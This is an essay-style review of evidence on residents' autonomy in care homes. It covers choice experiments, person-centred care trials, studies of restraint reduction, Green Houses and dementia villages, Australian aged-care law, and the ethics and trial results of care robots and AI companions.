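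These figures may overstate what a home could achieve by offering more choice. Some of the measures of autonomy included whether residents enjoyed what they did, or felt capable and close to other people, which is already a large part of feeling well. The correlation was 0.26 for "autonomy support" (feeling heard, respected and empowered). Residents' mood and health may also affect how much choice they get, since it is easier to offer choices to a cheerful woman who can walk to the dining room than to a depressed one who needs two aides and a hoist.

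In a search that ended in May 2022, Bradshaw and colleagues found only two randomised trials of programmes meant to support residents' autonomy. In one, a programme to help people adjust to residential life reduced their anxiety. In the other, residents became more physically active after playing a giant board game designed to make them exercise. The trials were too different to combine, and the board game would probably make residents more active even if it did not increase their autonomy.

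There is better evidence for person-centred care, which staff plan around each resident's preferences and history. In a trial in three American nursing homes, researchers interviewed residents about their quality of life, then randomly assigned only some of them a care plan based on the interview. Quality of life improved in the group with care plans and was still better after 180 days.

Clive Ballard and colleagues ran a much larger trial of a British programme called WHELD, reported in *Impact of Person-Centred Care Training and Person-Centred Activities* (2018). They assigned 69 homes, with 847 residents who had dementia, to either the programme or their usual care. Assigning many homes largely avoids the problem with the two floors in Connecticut, because a flu outbreak or an excellent nurse in one home will have little effect on the average of more than thirty homes.

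Staff in the WHELD homes learned to give person-centred care and spent an extra hour a week with each resident on activities the resident liked. After nine months, quality of life had improved by 0.24 standard deviations compared with the other homes, and agitation had fallen by about as much. An improvement of that size would move a resident ranked in the middle of a group of 100 up nine or ten places. However, staff rated quality of life on the residents' behalf, and those in the WHELD homes knew they had received the training. An extra hour of company would also do many people good even if they didn't choose how to spend it.

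None of this isolates the effect of choice. *A Controlled Trial of an Intervention to Increase Resident Choice* (Schnelle, Rahman and colleagues, 2013) came closer, and it shows why such trials are hard to run. For 12 weeks, researchers trained aides in four American homes to ask residents when they wanted to get up, what to wear, when they wanted help with the toilet and where to eat. By the end, aides still offered a choice about getting up or dressing only about a third of the time, up from a fifth before. If a trial like this found no effect on mood, the reason might be that choice doesn't affect mood, or that few residents had been given much of it.

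In a Dutch study, *The Support of Autonomy for Nursing Home Residents with Dementia*, Hoek, Verbeek and colleagues (2019) saw the same obstacle in ordinary care. They watched the morning care of 55 residents and found that individual staff took over tasks whether or not the resident could make the choice herself. More recently, in *Choice on the menu in residential aged care*, Wheeler, Abbey and Capra (2025) interviewed residents before and after one home introduced restaurant-style meals with more dishes. The interviews can show what a wider menu means to residents, but with one home and no comparison group, they can't measure its effect on their welfare.

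More control isn't always welcome. Rodin warned in *Aging and Health* (1986) that people differ more in how much control they want as they get older, and that more control can bring stress, worry and self-blame. Some residents quoted by Bradshaw and colleagues wanted to make their own beds, arrange their own closets and have staff knock before coming in. Others were glad to give up cooking, and one said she could no longer manage living alone "and I didn't want to".

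More choice, offered by attentive staff, probably improves many residents' mood a little. There is little evidence that it improves physical health, and the claim that it prolongs life still depends on those 20 deaths in Connecticut. None of the trials let a healthy person control her money, choose her doctor or come and go as she pleased, so nobody knows how someone like Irene would fare if she regained those freedoms, or how sixty years without them would affect her.

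### If choice had no effect on health

Even if the strongest claims for these experiments were true, and a plant and a choice of film night really did halve the death rate, that would be a weak argument for giving Irene control of her life. Her home could get the same benefit by handing out plants and adding a second film night, while still managing her money. If the benefit came from perceived control, the home might not even need to offer real choices, since a thermostat that wasn't connected to anything could have the same effect.

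Most people would think the fake thermostat wrongs Irene even if she sleeps better for it, so their objection can't only be that lack of control is bad for her health. The review *Older people's perceived autonomy in residential care* found that residents connect autonomy with respect, dignity and being seen as an individual. A woman who wants staff to knock usually wants this for reasons other than her health. It is hard to see why an 80-year-old should have to prove that choosing her own dinner lowers her risk of death when nobody asks this of a 45-year-old.

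A hedonist would disagree, because hedonists think only pleasure counts. On this view, the experiments are the right evidence, and a trial that found no effect on mood would show that choice was worth very little to the residents in it. For anyone who thinks autonomy is part of a good life, or that people have a right to it, such a trial would remove only one of the arguments for choice.

The extra staff time still matters on any of these views. In the trial of morning care, aides took one to two minutes longer with each resident after they learned to offer choices. An aide who has ten people to get up would need an extra 10 to 20 minutes every morning, and in a short-staffed home the last resident would spend that time waiting for the toilet.

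## Observation of care homes and attempts to redesign them

Some researchers have watched what happens in care homes instead of running trials. Observation can't measure a home's effect on its residents as well as a good trial can, but it can show how residents lose control of their days even when nobody intends it.

### How residents lose control

Goffman spent a year in the mid-1950s at St Elizabeths, a mental hospital in Washington, where he was officially an assistant to the athletic director. In *Asylums* (1961) he described how such places wear down a person's sense of being in charge. Staff take away a new patient's clothes, money and small belongings. She has to ask permission for things she used to do without thinking, such as making a telephone call. Staff give back a few ordinary comforts as privileges, which they can withdraw. If she objects, they may treat the objection as a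 symptom.

Goffman counted homes for the aged among his total institutions. Irene's choice of pudding resembles what he called a privilege, since nobody outside a home thinks of choosing a pudding as a concession. He also used the term "colonization" for inmates building a contented life out of whatever the institution provides and coming to treat it as all there is. A visitor could not easily tell such a resident from one whom the home suited.

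St Elizabeths held many of its patients by force, and Goffman collected telling examples instead of counting how often things happened. He admitted that he probably saw the hospital too much as a middle-class man would, and that he may have felt distress for patients who minded the conditions less than he did.

For *The Last Refuge* (1962), the sociologist Peter Townsend visited 173 old people's homes in England and Wales, many of them former workhouses, and worked for a time as an attendant in one. He found residents who hardly knew one another despite living close together, had little to do, and gradually stopped making their own decisions. He thought sheltered flats and help at home should largely replace communal homes.

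Many of the residents Townsend studied were fit enough to live outside an institution with some support, and had moved in because they were poor or had no family. That makes them more like Irene than most residents today are. But they lived in bleak dormitories under strict rules, so Townsend's findings can't show how they would have fared in comfortable homes.

Margret Baltes, a psychologist who worked in the United States and Germany, explained how even kind staff can make people passive. From the late 1970s, her observers recorded what residents did and how the people around them responded. Staff usually responded at once when a resident needed or accepted help with washing or dressing, but mostly ignored residents who managed alone. Baltes called these patterns the dependency-support and independence-ignore scripts.

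Suppose a resident with stiff fingers takes ten minutes to button her blouse. The aide is pleased and uses the time to help somebody else. The next morning the resident says she can't manage, so the aide sits down, does the buttons and chats with her. If this is the most company the resident will get before lunch, she has a good reason to stop doing her own buttons, and after a few months without practice she may really be unable to.

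This differs from learned helplessness, in which nothing an animal does has any effect. The resident's helplessness brings her company. Baltes thought dependence could be sensible for a frail person, who might save her strength for something she cares about more than doing up her buttons. Even so, when Baltes and her colleagues trained staff to encourage independence, residents did more for themselves, so at least some had been doing less than they could.

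Baltes studied washing and dressing, but the same thing could happen with decisions about money or doctors. If Irene gets a friendly chat whenever she says "whatever you think best" and a brisk answer whenever she disagrees, she may gradually stop disagreeing, even though nobody has forbidden it.

### Assisted living and the Eden Alternative

Many general readers know about attempts to redesign care homes from *Being Mortal* (2014), by the American surgeon Atul Gawande. He tells the stories largely through the founders, whom he admires.

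Keren Brown Wilson's mother had a stroke at 55 and spent the rest of her life in institutions. In 1983 Wilson opened a building in Portland, Oregon, for people frail enough to qualify for a nursing home. Each tenant had a private flat with a kitchen and a front door that locked. Tenants set their own heating, could keep pets and could eat food that a nurse would have advised against. According to Gawande, the state monitored them and found that their health did not decline, their depression lessened and their care cost the public about 20% less than a nursing home would have. But the tenants had volunteered for something new, so they may have been unusually keen to run their own lives.

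Wilson called this assisted living, but many facilities that took up the name did not follow her model. Gawande cites a 2003 survey in which only 11% of assisted living facilities offered both privacy and enough services for frail people to stay. Wilson's tenants could lock their own doors, but most dementia units in assisted living now keep the exits locked so that residents can't leave on their own.

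A home's rules seem to affect how autonomous its residents feel. *Older people's perceived autonomy in residential care* reviews a survey of 412 assisted living residents, who felt more autonomous where policies gave them more choice. The same review includes a comparison by Boyle in which 214 residents of institutions reported more opportunity to choose than 44 people receiving care at home. Differences in health may explain some of this, but home care can also limit choice, for example when a woman can't get out of bed until an aide arrives at ten.

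To make nursing homes livelier, the physician Bill Thomas started the Eden Alternative in the early 1990s, bringing animals, plants and visiting children into an 80-bed home in New York State. He blamed boredom, loneliness and helplessness for much of residents' suffering. Gawande reports that the home's residents took about half as many prescription drugs as those in a nearby home and that 15% fewer of them died. Thomas attributed the lower death rate to people's need for a reason to live. But comparing two homes has the same weakness as comparing two floors in the plant experiment.

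The Eden Alternative had spread to more than 200 homes by the time *Meeting the demographic challenges ahead* reviewed it, and most studies associated it with less boredom and helplessness. But Mary Thoesen Coleman and colleagues compared an Eden home with another home in 2002 and found no benefit in survival, infections, thinking or everyday functioning after a year.

It is also unclear how much the animals matter. Dutch "green care farms" combine dementia care with farming. According to *Home‐ and community‐level predictors of social connection in nursing home residents*, people on these farms had more social interaction than residents of traditional nursing homes, but not more than residents of ordinary small-scale homes. Perhaps most of the benefit comes from living in a small household, and the animals are a bonus for people who like them.

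### Green House homes and the problem of selection

Thomas later developed the Green House, a self-contained home for about ten people who need nursing home care. Residents have private rooms and bathrooms and share a kitchen and a dining table. Aides have wider responsibilities than usual, while nurses and doctors visit. *Resident outcomes in small-house nursing homes* (Rosalie Kane and colleagues, 2007) evaluated the first four Green Houses, in Tupelo, Mississippi. The study followed their 40 residents for two years, along with 40 people in the nursing home that had set up the Green Houses and 40 in another home with the same owner.

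Buchholz and Lorber (2007), who summarised the study for one of its funders, report that Green House residents rated their lives better than residents of the parent home did on seven of 11 measures, and better than residents of the other home did on four. They rated their lives worse on none. The clearest gains included privacy, dignity and autonomy. Fewer Green House residents were depressed or spent their days in bed. They took part in fewer organised activities but went on more social outings, which is roughly what one would expect of people who can decline organised activities.

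The researchers adjusted for differences in age, sex and disability, but residents were not randomly assigned to the houses. Larger studies show why that matters. *Green House Adoption and Nursing Home Quality* (Afendulis, Caudry and colleagues, 2016) compared 15 nursing homes that added Green Houses with 223 similar homes that did not. Residents of the new houses had fewer hospital readmissions and pressure sores, and fewer were confined to bed, but these gains did not appear across the organisations as a whole. *The Impact of Green House Adoption on Medicare Spending and Utilization* (Grabowski, Afendulis and colleagues, 2016) found a similar pattern in costs. Annual Medicare spending on hospital and similar care fell by $7,746 per Green House resident, but a rise in the older units appeared to offset part of the saving.

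The older units may have got worse, perhaps because the best aides moved to the new houses. Or the healthier residents may have moved, which could produce the same figures without helping anyone. Suppose a home has 100 residents, 20 of them with pressure sores, and 40 people move into new houses, four of whom have sores. The rate is now 10% in the new houses and 27% in the old building, although the same 20 people have sores.

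Residents also choose homes that suit their tastes. Someone who likes quiet and her own bathroom will apply for a Green House, while someone who loves bingo may stay where she is. Both could report being happy, and both could be worse off if they swapped. A case study of either home can therefore show that an arrangement is possible, such as nursing home care without a nurses' station down the corridor, but not how an average resident would feel there.

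Green Houses may also do well because they have more staff. *Analysis of Green House Home Performance* (Andersen, DeVries and colleagues, 2025) found that 53 sites with Green Houses provided 56% more aide time than the national average, after adjusting for residents' needs. That could account for many of the benefits even if residents had no more say than before. *New Evidence on the Green House Model of Nursing Home Care* (Zimmerman, Bowers and colleagues, 2015) also found that practice was inconsistent across the homes and sometimes differed from the model.

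### Dementia villages

De Hogeweyk, a nursing home near Amsterdam, opened in 2009 and is laid out as a small village with streets, shops and gardens. All its residents have advanced dementia. Costello's *Is this Dutch dementia village ethical* describes one resident, Geert, who listens to music outside the concert hall, plans to buy chocolates and meets a friend at the pub to read the newspapers. Jannette Spiering, a co-founder, complains in The Love Post's *The Hogeweyk Village* that risk aversion stifles changes that would improve residents' lives.

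The dementia village has become famous despite very little evidence of its effects. Hiligsmann's *Evaluation of Dementia Friendly Initiatives* (2023) found no quantitative evaluation of any dementia village in the literature up to November 2022. In *Navigating new pathways* (2026), Lillekroken, Hessevaagbakke and colleagues still knew of no study that had tested whether villages improve residents' functioning or quality of life.

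*Healthcare Utilization Among Older Adults With Dementia in France* (2026) compares residents of a similar village in south-west France with nursing home residents, weighted to make the groups similar. In an average quarter, 6.4% of the villagers went into hospital, compared with 11.1% of the nursing home residents. Among those who died, 9% of the villagers died in hospital, compared with 31% of the nursing home residents. The researchers warn that the groups may still have differed in health. Good care for dying people could also produce these results without giving anyone more freedom.

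Hélène Amieva leads the evaluation of that village. In the village's own report, *Very encouraging first lessons*, she calls it "spectacular" that residents showed no cognitive decline in their first six to 12 months. The BBC's *Landais Alzheimer* reports that she contrasts this with the faster decline researchers usually see when people enter an institution. However, she is comparing the residents with other people seen in the past, and the averages may leave out residents who died or became too ill for the tests.

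Lillekroken and colleagues interviewed 53 staff at two Norwegian villages, all of whom had worked in traditional nursing homes. Residents who had moved from homes with locked doors at first asked whether they were allowed outside. Later, some went on long walks with poles every Tuesday, even in rain and snow. But a fence surrounds each village. One woman became upset whenever she reached the locked door at reception, and told staff, "This is a prison." They replied that she could go wherever she liked, but she knew she couldn't get out.

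For *Beyond attendance* (Zhang, Chaudhury and colleagues, 2026), a researcher spent 100 hours observing a Canadian village based on De Hogeweyk. Staff reminded one another that residents were free to skip activities. But most residents went only if somebody invited them, found their glasses, helped them to the toilet and took them across the courtyard. Staff tended to invite people they knew would come, so the same residents went each time. An art therapist advised colleagues to tell one resident that his painting of a cat was waiting for him, and not to give him a choice.

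One evening a relative asked an aide to move a resident's bath because the resident loved singing and there was a sing-along that night. The aide passed the message on, but staff bathed the resident anyway and she missed the sing-along. The village had a better building and a much better philosophy than Townsend's workhouses, but her evening still depended on the bath schedule.

### What happened when homes stopped tying people down

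Care homes have long used belts, bedrails and fixed tables to keep residents from getting up, mainly to prevent falls. These restraints are a useful test of whether safety requires a loss of freedom, because the loss is obvious and researchers can count the falls.

In the 1980s, American nursing homes physically restrained around 40% of their residents. The Nursing Home Reform Act of 1987 banned restraint for discipline or for the convenience of staff, and the share of residents restrained later fell to a few per cent. Mary Tinetti and colleagues followed 397 nursing home residents in Connecticut as the law was taking effect. Seventeen per cent of the restrained residents had a serious injury from a fall, compared with 5% of the others. Staff presumably restrained the people they thought most likely to fall, so the comparison probably makes restraint look worse than it was, but it is still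 hard to reconcile with the idea that restraint kept people safe.

Richard Neufeld and colleagues reported in 1999 on 16 homes that cut the share of residents they restrained from 41% to 4%. Falls and minor injuries rose, but serious injuries became less common. This may be because people grow weaker when they can't move about, and because someone who climbs over a bedrail has further to fall. The homes had agreed to take part and had help from the researchers, so they may have managed the change better than others would.

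Randomised trials outside the United States had less dramatic results. Cochrane's *Interventions for preventing and reducing the use of physical restraints* (2023) covers 11 studies with 19,003 participants. Programmes that changed a home's policies, and trained some staff to help their colleagues avoid using restraints, cut the number of restrained residents by about 14% and the number in belts by almost half. The reviewers found little or no effect on falls or injuries, though they had low confidence in that result. Prescriptions for drugs that alter behaviour did not rise, so staff probably didn't replace the belts with sedatives.

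The trials are less reassuring about falls than they seem. According to Newswise's *Supportive managers reduce care home restraint use*, the programmes would reduce the number of restrained residents from 274 to 236 in every 1,000. Even a large effect on falls among those 38 people would barely change the total number of falls. Any benefits to them would also barely change the average for all residents, which may be why the one trial that measured quality of life found little or no difference.

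The evidence suggests that for decades homes took away a basic freedom in return for very little protection. Not every freedom is safe, and Irene might well break a hip if her home let her use the icy back steps. But the home should have evidence for each ban, because belts and bedrails also seemed like common sense.

### Relatives who wanted staff to insist

Some families think care homes now leave too much to residents. Mortensen, Nåden and colleagues (2024), in *A qualitative study of family members' perspectives regarding decision-making*, interviewed 13 relatives of people in three Norwegian nursing homes. One woman said her mother could refuse supper and then have very low blood sugar in the morning. Another relative compared neglected washing and toothbrushing to jumping from a balcony, except that the harm takes longer. Several thought staff gave up too quickly, out of goodwill or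 fear of being accused of coercion.

They wanted staff to find out why a resident said no, rather than use force. One daughter first thought that her father, once a very proper man, had stopped caring about his appearance, but later decided that washing hurt him. If she was right, accepting his refusal without treating the pain would not have respected his values. Feinberg's soft paternalism allows this kind of inquiry, and so does Jaworska's view that carers should help people act on the values they still hold.

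The relatives also proposed a test for doubtful cases. If a resident seems content after her shower, staff should persuade her again next time, and if she is angry, they should accept her refusal from then on. This is sensible for a woman with dementia who forgets that she likes showers. It would be a bad rule for Irene, because enjoying one film wouldn't entitle anyone to make her watch the next. Staff could also mistake a resident's resignation for contentment.

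Thirteen relatives are too few to show how often too much respect for choice harms residents. Most of the residents had some cognitive impairment, and pandemic rules limited what their visitors could see. The relatives' interests can also differ from the residents'. *Dementia Care Work Situated Between Professional and Regulatory Codes of Ethics*, based on interviews with 31 Norwegian care workers, found that relatives often wanted more force than staff were willing to use. One home care worker described families who refused to visit until their mother had washed.

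Still, the danger raised in the complaint is real. Mortensen and colleagues cite research in which staff used autonomy as a reason for not giving necessary care. An aide with ten people to wash saves time whenever one of them says no. Short-staffed homes can excuse neglect as respect for choice as easily as they can justify controlling residents on safety grounds. One son in the same study visited his mother at a mealtime and heard staff refuse to take her to the toilet. They left her in soiled underwear, then one asked what she would like for dinner.

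### Residents' rights in law

If Irene's home were a certified American nursing home, much of its routine would break federal rules. Residents of certified homes have the right to choose their doctor, manage their own money, receive visitors and decide when to get up and go to bed. Irene could ask staff to look after her money, but they couldn't require it. Homes don't always honour these rights. In Schnelle's trial, which took place in American homes, aides usually offered residents no choice about getting up, even after training.

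Australia has gone further in writing the trade-off between safety and freedom into law. Its Aged Care Act 2024 came into force on 1 November 2025, after a royal commission documented widespread neglect and overuse of restraint. Under the Act's statement of rights, people who receive publicly funded care may make their own decisions about their care, money and possessions, with help if they need it. The Act also comes close to creating a legal right to the dignity of risk, because it lets them take personal risks, including for the sake of their quality of life, social life or sexual relationships.

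The same statement includes a right to safe, high-quality care, and a provider may limit one right when it conflicts with another or with somebody else's rights. Homes may restrain residents, but only as a last resort, in the least restrictive way and for the shortest time necessary. If Mrs White lived in an Australian home and wanted to walk to the shop alone, staff would have to start from her right to go. They could discuss the route with her or offer to go with her, but they couldn't refuse just because she might fall.

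If they refused anyway, the Act would bar her from taking them to court for breaching the statement. She could complain to a commissioner, and the regulator can act against providers that have no proper system for respecting residents' rights. This protects homes from being sued over every refused walk, but it leaves residents dependent on officials to enforce their rights.

After 13 months, it is too early to know whether the Act has changed residents' days. Observing the same homes over several years would be more useful than complaint figures. Observers could count how often staff let a resident do something risky and how often somebody got hurt, and record what happens to residents who never complain. A law that relies on complaints may do little for someone like Irene, who says she is content and may not know that she could ask for her chequebook back.

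## Robots, monitoring and AI companions in elder care

So far, people have decided things for Irene and brought her breakfast. A home could give much of this work to machines, and some real homes have started to. Those homes are the closest existing example of comfort supplied by machines, although people still run them.

### What the machines do

Some of the machines help with physical work. *Granny and the robots* (Sharkey and Sharkey, 2012) describes a Japanese feeding robot, a robot that carries people from bed to wheelchair, and a powered suit that detects the wearer's nerve signals when she tries to move and adds to her strength. Ordinary hoists and powered wheelchairs are far more common. Other machines are used for monitoring. A pendant or wristwatch can call for help after a fall, and a sensor under the mattress can alert staff when someone gets out of bed.

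Companion machines are meant to entertain or comfort people. PARO, a robot seal about as heavy as a newborn baby, moves its flippers and opens its eyes when someone strokes it. UW Newsroom's *Social robots deserve our appreciation, bioethicist says* reports that some care facilities have robots that lead exercises, read stories and play games. Other companion machines hold conversations, including ElliQ, a tabletop device for older Americans living alone, and Hyodol, a South Korean talking doll.

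Governments are interested in care robots mainly because they expect to run short of carers. Christian (2025) reports in *Computational Frameworks for Human Care* that in 2018 Japan's government predicted a shortfall of 370,000 carers by 2025, and that it had already spent over $300 million on care robot research. Care homes have been slower to adopt the robots. The anthropologist James Wright cites a 2019 national survey in which only about a tenth of Japanese care institutions had introduced one.

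### Ten weeks with a robot seal

Moyle, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Use of a Robotic Seal as a Therapeutic Tool*, ran what was then the largest trial of PARO, the robotic seal, with 415 residents with dementia in 28 Australian homes. They randomly assigned the homes to three groups. In nine homes, an assistant gave each resident the seal for 15 minutes on three afternoons a week, left them alone with it and later collected it. In ten homes, residents got a PARO with its robotic features disabled, making it a soft toy. The other nine homes continued their usual care.

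The researchers filmed the residents and timed how long they looked at the seal, talked to it, or seemed pleased or agitated. Over the ten weeks, residents looked at the working seal more than at the toy. The difference was 0.61 standard deviations, enough to move a middle-ranked resident up about 23 places in a group of 100. They also talked to the working seal slightly more, but it did not make them clearly happier or calmer than the toy did.

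Compared with usual care, the seal increased pleasure by 0.20 standard deviations and reduced agitation on film by 0.12. Staff ratings of agitation showed no difference, though many staff never completed the forms. The effect on pleasure also shrank over time:

| Week | Extra pleasure with the seal, compared with usual care | Extra looking at the seal, compared with the toy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.59 |
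| 5 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.68 |
| 15, five weeks after the sessions ended | No clear difference | Not reported |

The robotic seal PARO continued to hold residents' attention better than the soft toy, but gave them less and less pleasure. A few residents got angry, for instance because the seal interrupted them or the assistant took it away. Moyle and colleagues conclude that a soft toy may be enough when money is short, and that homes should not use PARO to replace staff time.

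Other trials had similar results. *Effectiveness of Companion Robot Care for Dementia* (Lu and colleagues, 2021) pooled 13 studies of companion robots. *The use of technology by seniors with neurocognitive disorders in long-term care* summarises its results as a significant change in agitation but not in depression or quality of life. Lu and colleagues also list a PARO study in which residents' step counts and daytime activity fell. Staff may be glad when a restless resident sits down, but she may get weaker if she sits for longer every day.

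### Whether a machine can care about anyone

The philosopher Robert Sparrow and the aged-care consultant Linda Sparrow think that a robot seal good enough to make residents feel loved would usually harm them. Their paper *In the hands of machines?* (2006) argues that a resident feels cared for by a robot only because she believes, perhaps unconsciously, that it cares about her, which it doesn't. Most people want to be loved, not just to believe that they are, so she doesn't get what she wants, and whoever designed the robot to produce the belief has deceived her. Sparrow and Sparrow compare her to a person in Nozick's experience machine. They accept that someone might enjoy a robot without being fooled, but liken this to having an interesting view from the window.

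Sharkey and Sharkey reply that people can play along. They cite research by Sherry Turkle in which children kept treating two robots as possible friends even after researchers had shown them the machinery. An old woman may talk to a robot seal much as other people talk to their cars, knowing it is a machine. In *Families of dementia patients see positive effect of social robot seal*, Wendy Moyle told Reuters Health that the families in the Australian trial didn't find PARO demeaning. Playing along is harder for someone with advanced dementia, and for her the seal raises the same problems as other well-meant lies.

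Robert Sparrow later made an argument that doesn't depend on deception. In *Robots in aged care* (2015), he imagines a windowless nursing home between two factories, where nobody but the residents has set foot for five years. Beds lift the residents, a machine like "a cross between an octopus and a car wash" bathes them, and relatives visit through a robot with a screen. The residents laugh and chat with their robot companions, and seem happy.

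Sparrow calls this a dystopia because the residents lack two objective goods, recognition and respect. Recognition means having relationships with people who acknowledge us as particular individuals and valued members of a community. Respect means that other people give our aims the same weight as anyone else's. Both are relations between people, so on this view a robot can't supply them, however happy it makes the residents. A hedonist would disagree, because hedonists judge how good a life is for someone only by how pleasant it is.

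The example combines two separate changes, though, since machines do all the work and nobody comes in. If relatives visited every afternoon and staff played cards with the residents while machines lifted people and cleaned the floors, the home would seem much less bleak. The loss of human company probably explains most people's horror at the building, and whether machines cause that loss depends on how homes use the staff time that machines save.

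Sparrow and Sparrow expect homes to cut staff. They report that staffing made up 75–80% of operating costs in Australian homes for people with high care needs. They add that the cleaner can be the person a lonely resident talks to most, so even a robot vacuum cleaner might leave her with less conversation.

In *Sociable Robots for Later Life*, the bioethicist Nancy Jecker (2021) describes Li Wei, an 81-year-old widower in Hong Kong who has little company. His friends rarely get out or have gone into care, and his daughter visits less since she had a child who needs intensive support. Jecker argues that respecting his dignity requires reasonable efforts to bring his basic capabilities up to a minimum level. A future robot friend could help with several of Nussbaum's capabilities, including emotions, affiliation and play.

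Jecker responds to the objection that the robot wouldn't care about Li Wei by arguing that many valuable relationships are not reciprocal. For example, a carer can be devoted to an unconscious patient, and people can care about future generations. But in both examples, a person cares about others who can't care back. They suggest that Li Wei could gain something by becoming fond of a robot, but not that a robot could give him what he misses when his daughter doesn't come. Jecker would say that the robot's inner state doesn't matter if Li Wei laughs and feels affection again. That is reasonable if the robot is better than an empty flat, but it gives no reason to prefer the robot to a human visitor.

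Li Wei might still choose the robot, and an objective list theorist has to count that choice as good for him in one way. Sparrow answers that people choose from the options they have. If governments invest in robots and not in carers' wages, old people may eventually have to choose between a robot and no help, and many would adapt to the robot and say they were content. Designers would also have decided in advance which activities the robot supports. Sparrow and Sparrow therefore propose letting a representative group of older people question both roboticists and critics, then asking them to compare robots with realistic alternatives, such as fewer hours of human care.

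### When a machine is better than a person

Human care can be humiliating. Sharkey and Sharkey quote a woman's evidence to a British parliamentary committee about her husband, a very private man, who spent an hour and a half asking for a urine bottle in hospital. When she complained, a nurse told her not to worry because "we would have changed the sheets". A wheelchair that took him to the toilet on command would have spared him this.

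The man could decide that he needed the toilet, but he couldn't get there without somebody else's cooperation. In Collopy's terms, a machine under his control would restore some of his executional autonomy. The philosophers Jason Borenstein and Yvette Pearson, quoted in *The concept of social dignity as a yardstick to delimit ethical use*, hope that robots will free people from living at the mercy of "the needs or whims of human caregivers".

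Jecker adds that a robot doesn't get tired, lose its temper or steal. Even Sparrow accepts that some people might prefer a machine to bathe or dress them, because they find it embarrassing when a person does it.

Sparrow and Sparrow are less optimistic about control. They say that when a resident tells a cleaner where to put the armchair, she experiences her autonomy partly because another person takes her wishes seriously. A robot that moved the chair would satisfy her wish without giving her that experience. This may be true of the armchair, but a man who needs a urine bottle mostly wants the bottle. People probably differ about which tasks they want company for. One resident might love to feed herself with a robotic spoon, while another might prefer a slow lunch with an aide.

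### What happened in Japanese homes

Japan provides some evidence on whether robots replace staff. In *Robots and Labor in the Service Sector* (2021), the economists Karen Eggleston, Yong Suk Lee and Toshiaki Iizuka analysed a 2017 survey of 860 nursing homes. Homes that buy robots may differ from other homes in many ways, so the economists used regional differences in robot subsidies to estimate the effect of adopting robots. Homes that adopted robots employed more care workers and nurses on flexible contracts, and had less trouble keeping staff.

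This is some evidence against Sparrow and Sparrow's prediction, but Japanese homes were desperate for workers, so a manager there might use a robot to attract staff where an Australian manager would use it to save on wages. Staff numbers also don't show how long anyone spends talking to residents. *Robots and Labor in Nursing Homes* (2024), a later paper by the same economists, followed homes over time. Adopting robots was again associated with higher employment, especially for monitoring devices, and also with less use of restraints and fewer pressure sores. The paper can't rule out that the homes buying robots were already improving.

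Wright watched staff use three robots in one Japanese care home (*Robots Won't Save Japan*, 2023). Staff gave up on a lifting machine called Hug within days because wheeling it from room to room took time away from residents, and few residents could use it comfortably. Pepper, a humanoid robot, led afternoon exercises, but residents joined in only if a care worker stood next to it and copied its movements. Its songs became boring after a few weeks.

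PARO was more popular, but it also created work for staff. One resident kept trying to remove its fur, and another became so attached that she wouldn't eat or go to bed without it. None of the three machines saved labour. Wright studied only one home, and its robots are now old, so newer machines may do better. His observations help explain how a home can have both robots and extra staff, since somebody has to fetch, supervise and put away the robot.

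### Help, surveillance and control

Whether a device is good for an older person depends heavily on who controls it and what it replaces, not just on what it does. This applies both to walking aids, which help her get somewhere, and to door alarms, which alert other people that she is leaving.

| Device | A use that gives Irene more options | A use that gives her fewer |
|---|---|---|
| Robot wheelchair | She tells it to take her to the garden | Staff send it to bring her to the film |
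| Fall detector | She wears it so that she can walk to the shop alone | Her son uses it to check that she stays in |
| Door alarm | Staff unlock the door and rely on the alarm | Staff turn her back whenever it sounds |
| Companion robot | She switches it on when she wants to talk | Staff give it to her when she asks to go out |

In Sparrow's imagined care home, some residents steer their own wheelchairs while others seem to go wherever the chairs take them, so the number of wheelchairs doesn't show how many residents control where they go.

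Sharkey and Sharkey describe the best example of a monitoring system that left someone in control, a flat that Orpwood and colleagues fitted out for one man with dementia. If he left the cooker or the taps on, the system turned them off, but he could override it. When he got out of bed at night, the toilet light came on and a voice suggested going there. If he went near the front door at night, he heard a recording of his daughter encouraging him to go back to bed. He could still leave, and the system would then alert staff in the building. His sleep and continence improved. But this was only one man, and the designers had studied his habits in detail and consulted his daughter and carers, which a company selling thousands of identical sensors is unlikely to do.

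Such a system could easily go further. Sharkey and Sharkey imagine a robot that gently stops a woman from climbing on a chair to reach a cupboard, then one that takes away fattening food. They call this a possible slippery slope towards "authoritarian robotics". Each step could prevent some harm, much like the rules that Conly's tests might allow one at a time.

Monitoring threatens a resident's privacy even when nobody restricts what she does. Sharkey and Sharkey describe a 106-bed Japanese home that tested robot teddy bears, which timed how quickly residents answered questions and could report changes to staff. A resident who knows this may choose her words carefully around the bear, but she can't do that if she has forgotten it is monitoring her. Jenkins and Draper (2015), in *Care Monitoring and Companionship*, discuss possible conflicts between older people, relatives and professional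 carers when a care robot in the home also monitors its user. Sharkey and Sharkey suggest that a robot should have to ask permission before it starts monitoring and show clearly when it is doing so.

Better AI could make help more responsive. Christian describes inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system observes what someone does, works out what she is trying to achieve and adopts that goal. If it saw Irene reaching for a cup, it could hand it to her. The method works less well for a resident who can barely move, because she can't demonstrate what she wants. A good carer sometimes has to refuse a request, but a system that only learned to serve its user's goals would have no basis for refusing.

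### Companions that can talk

Sparrow and Sparrow wrote in 2006 that no existing robot could hold a normal adult's interest for more than a few hours. Early talking robots did little better. According to Sharkey and Sharkey, residents of one Japanese home liked a conversational robot called ifbot for about a month, but then it sat unused in a corner for most of two years. Language models have largely overcome this limitation because they can talk about nearly anything for as long as a person likes. A resident could discuss Schubert with one at three in the morning, when no aide has time to talk.

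People who use such companions often say they help. New York State's Office for the Aging gave ElliQ to hundreds of older people and in 2023 reported a 95% reduction in loneliness among users. But the office had no comparison group, and lonely people often feel better after a while anyway. Those who disliked the device may also have stopped using it before anyone asked them about it.

Experiments with comparison groups give more limited support. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2025), Julian De Freitas and colleagues found that talking to an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching videos. In a week-long study, people felt less lonely after their daily sessions. The participants were adults recruited online, not care home residents, and the human they talked to was a stranger, so the findings don't show that a chatbot is as good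 as a family member.

A longer trial was less encouraging. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 981 adults to different kinds of text or voice conversation with a chatbot for four weeks. Those who used it most each day ended up lonelier and socialised less with other people. However, participants chose how long to talk, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use. Every group used a chatbot, so the trial can't show how people would have felt without one.

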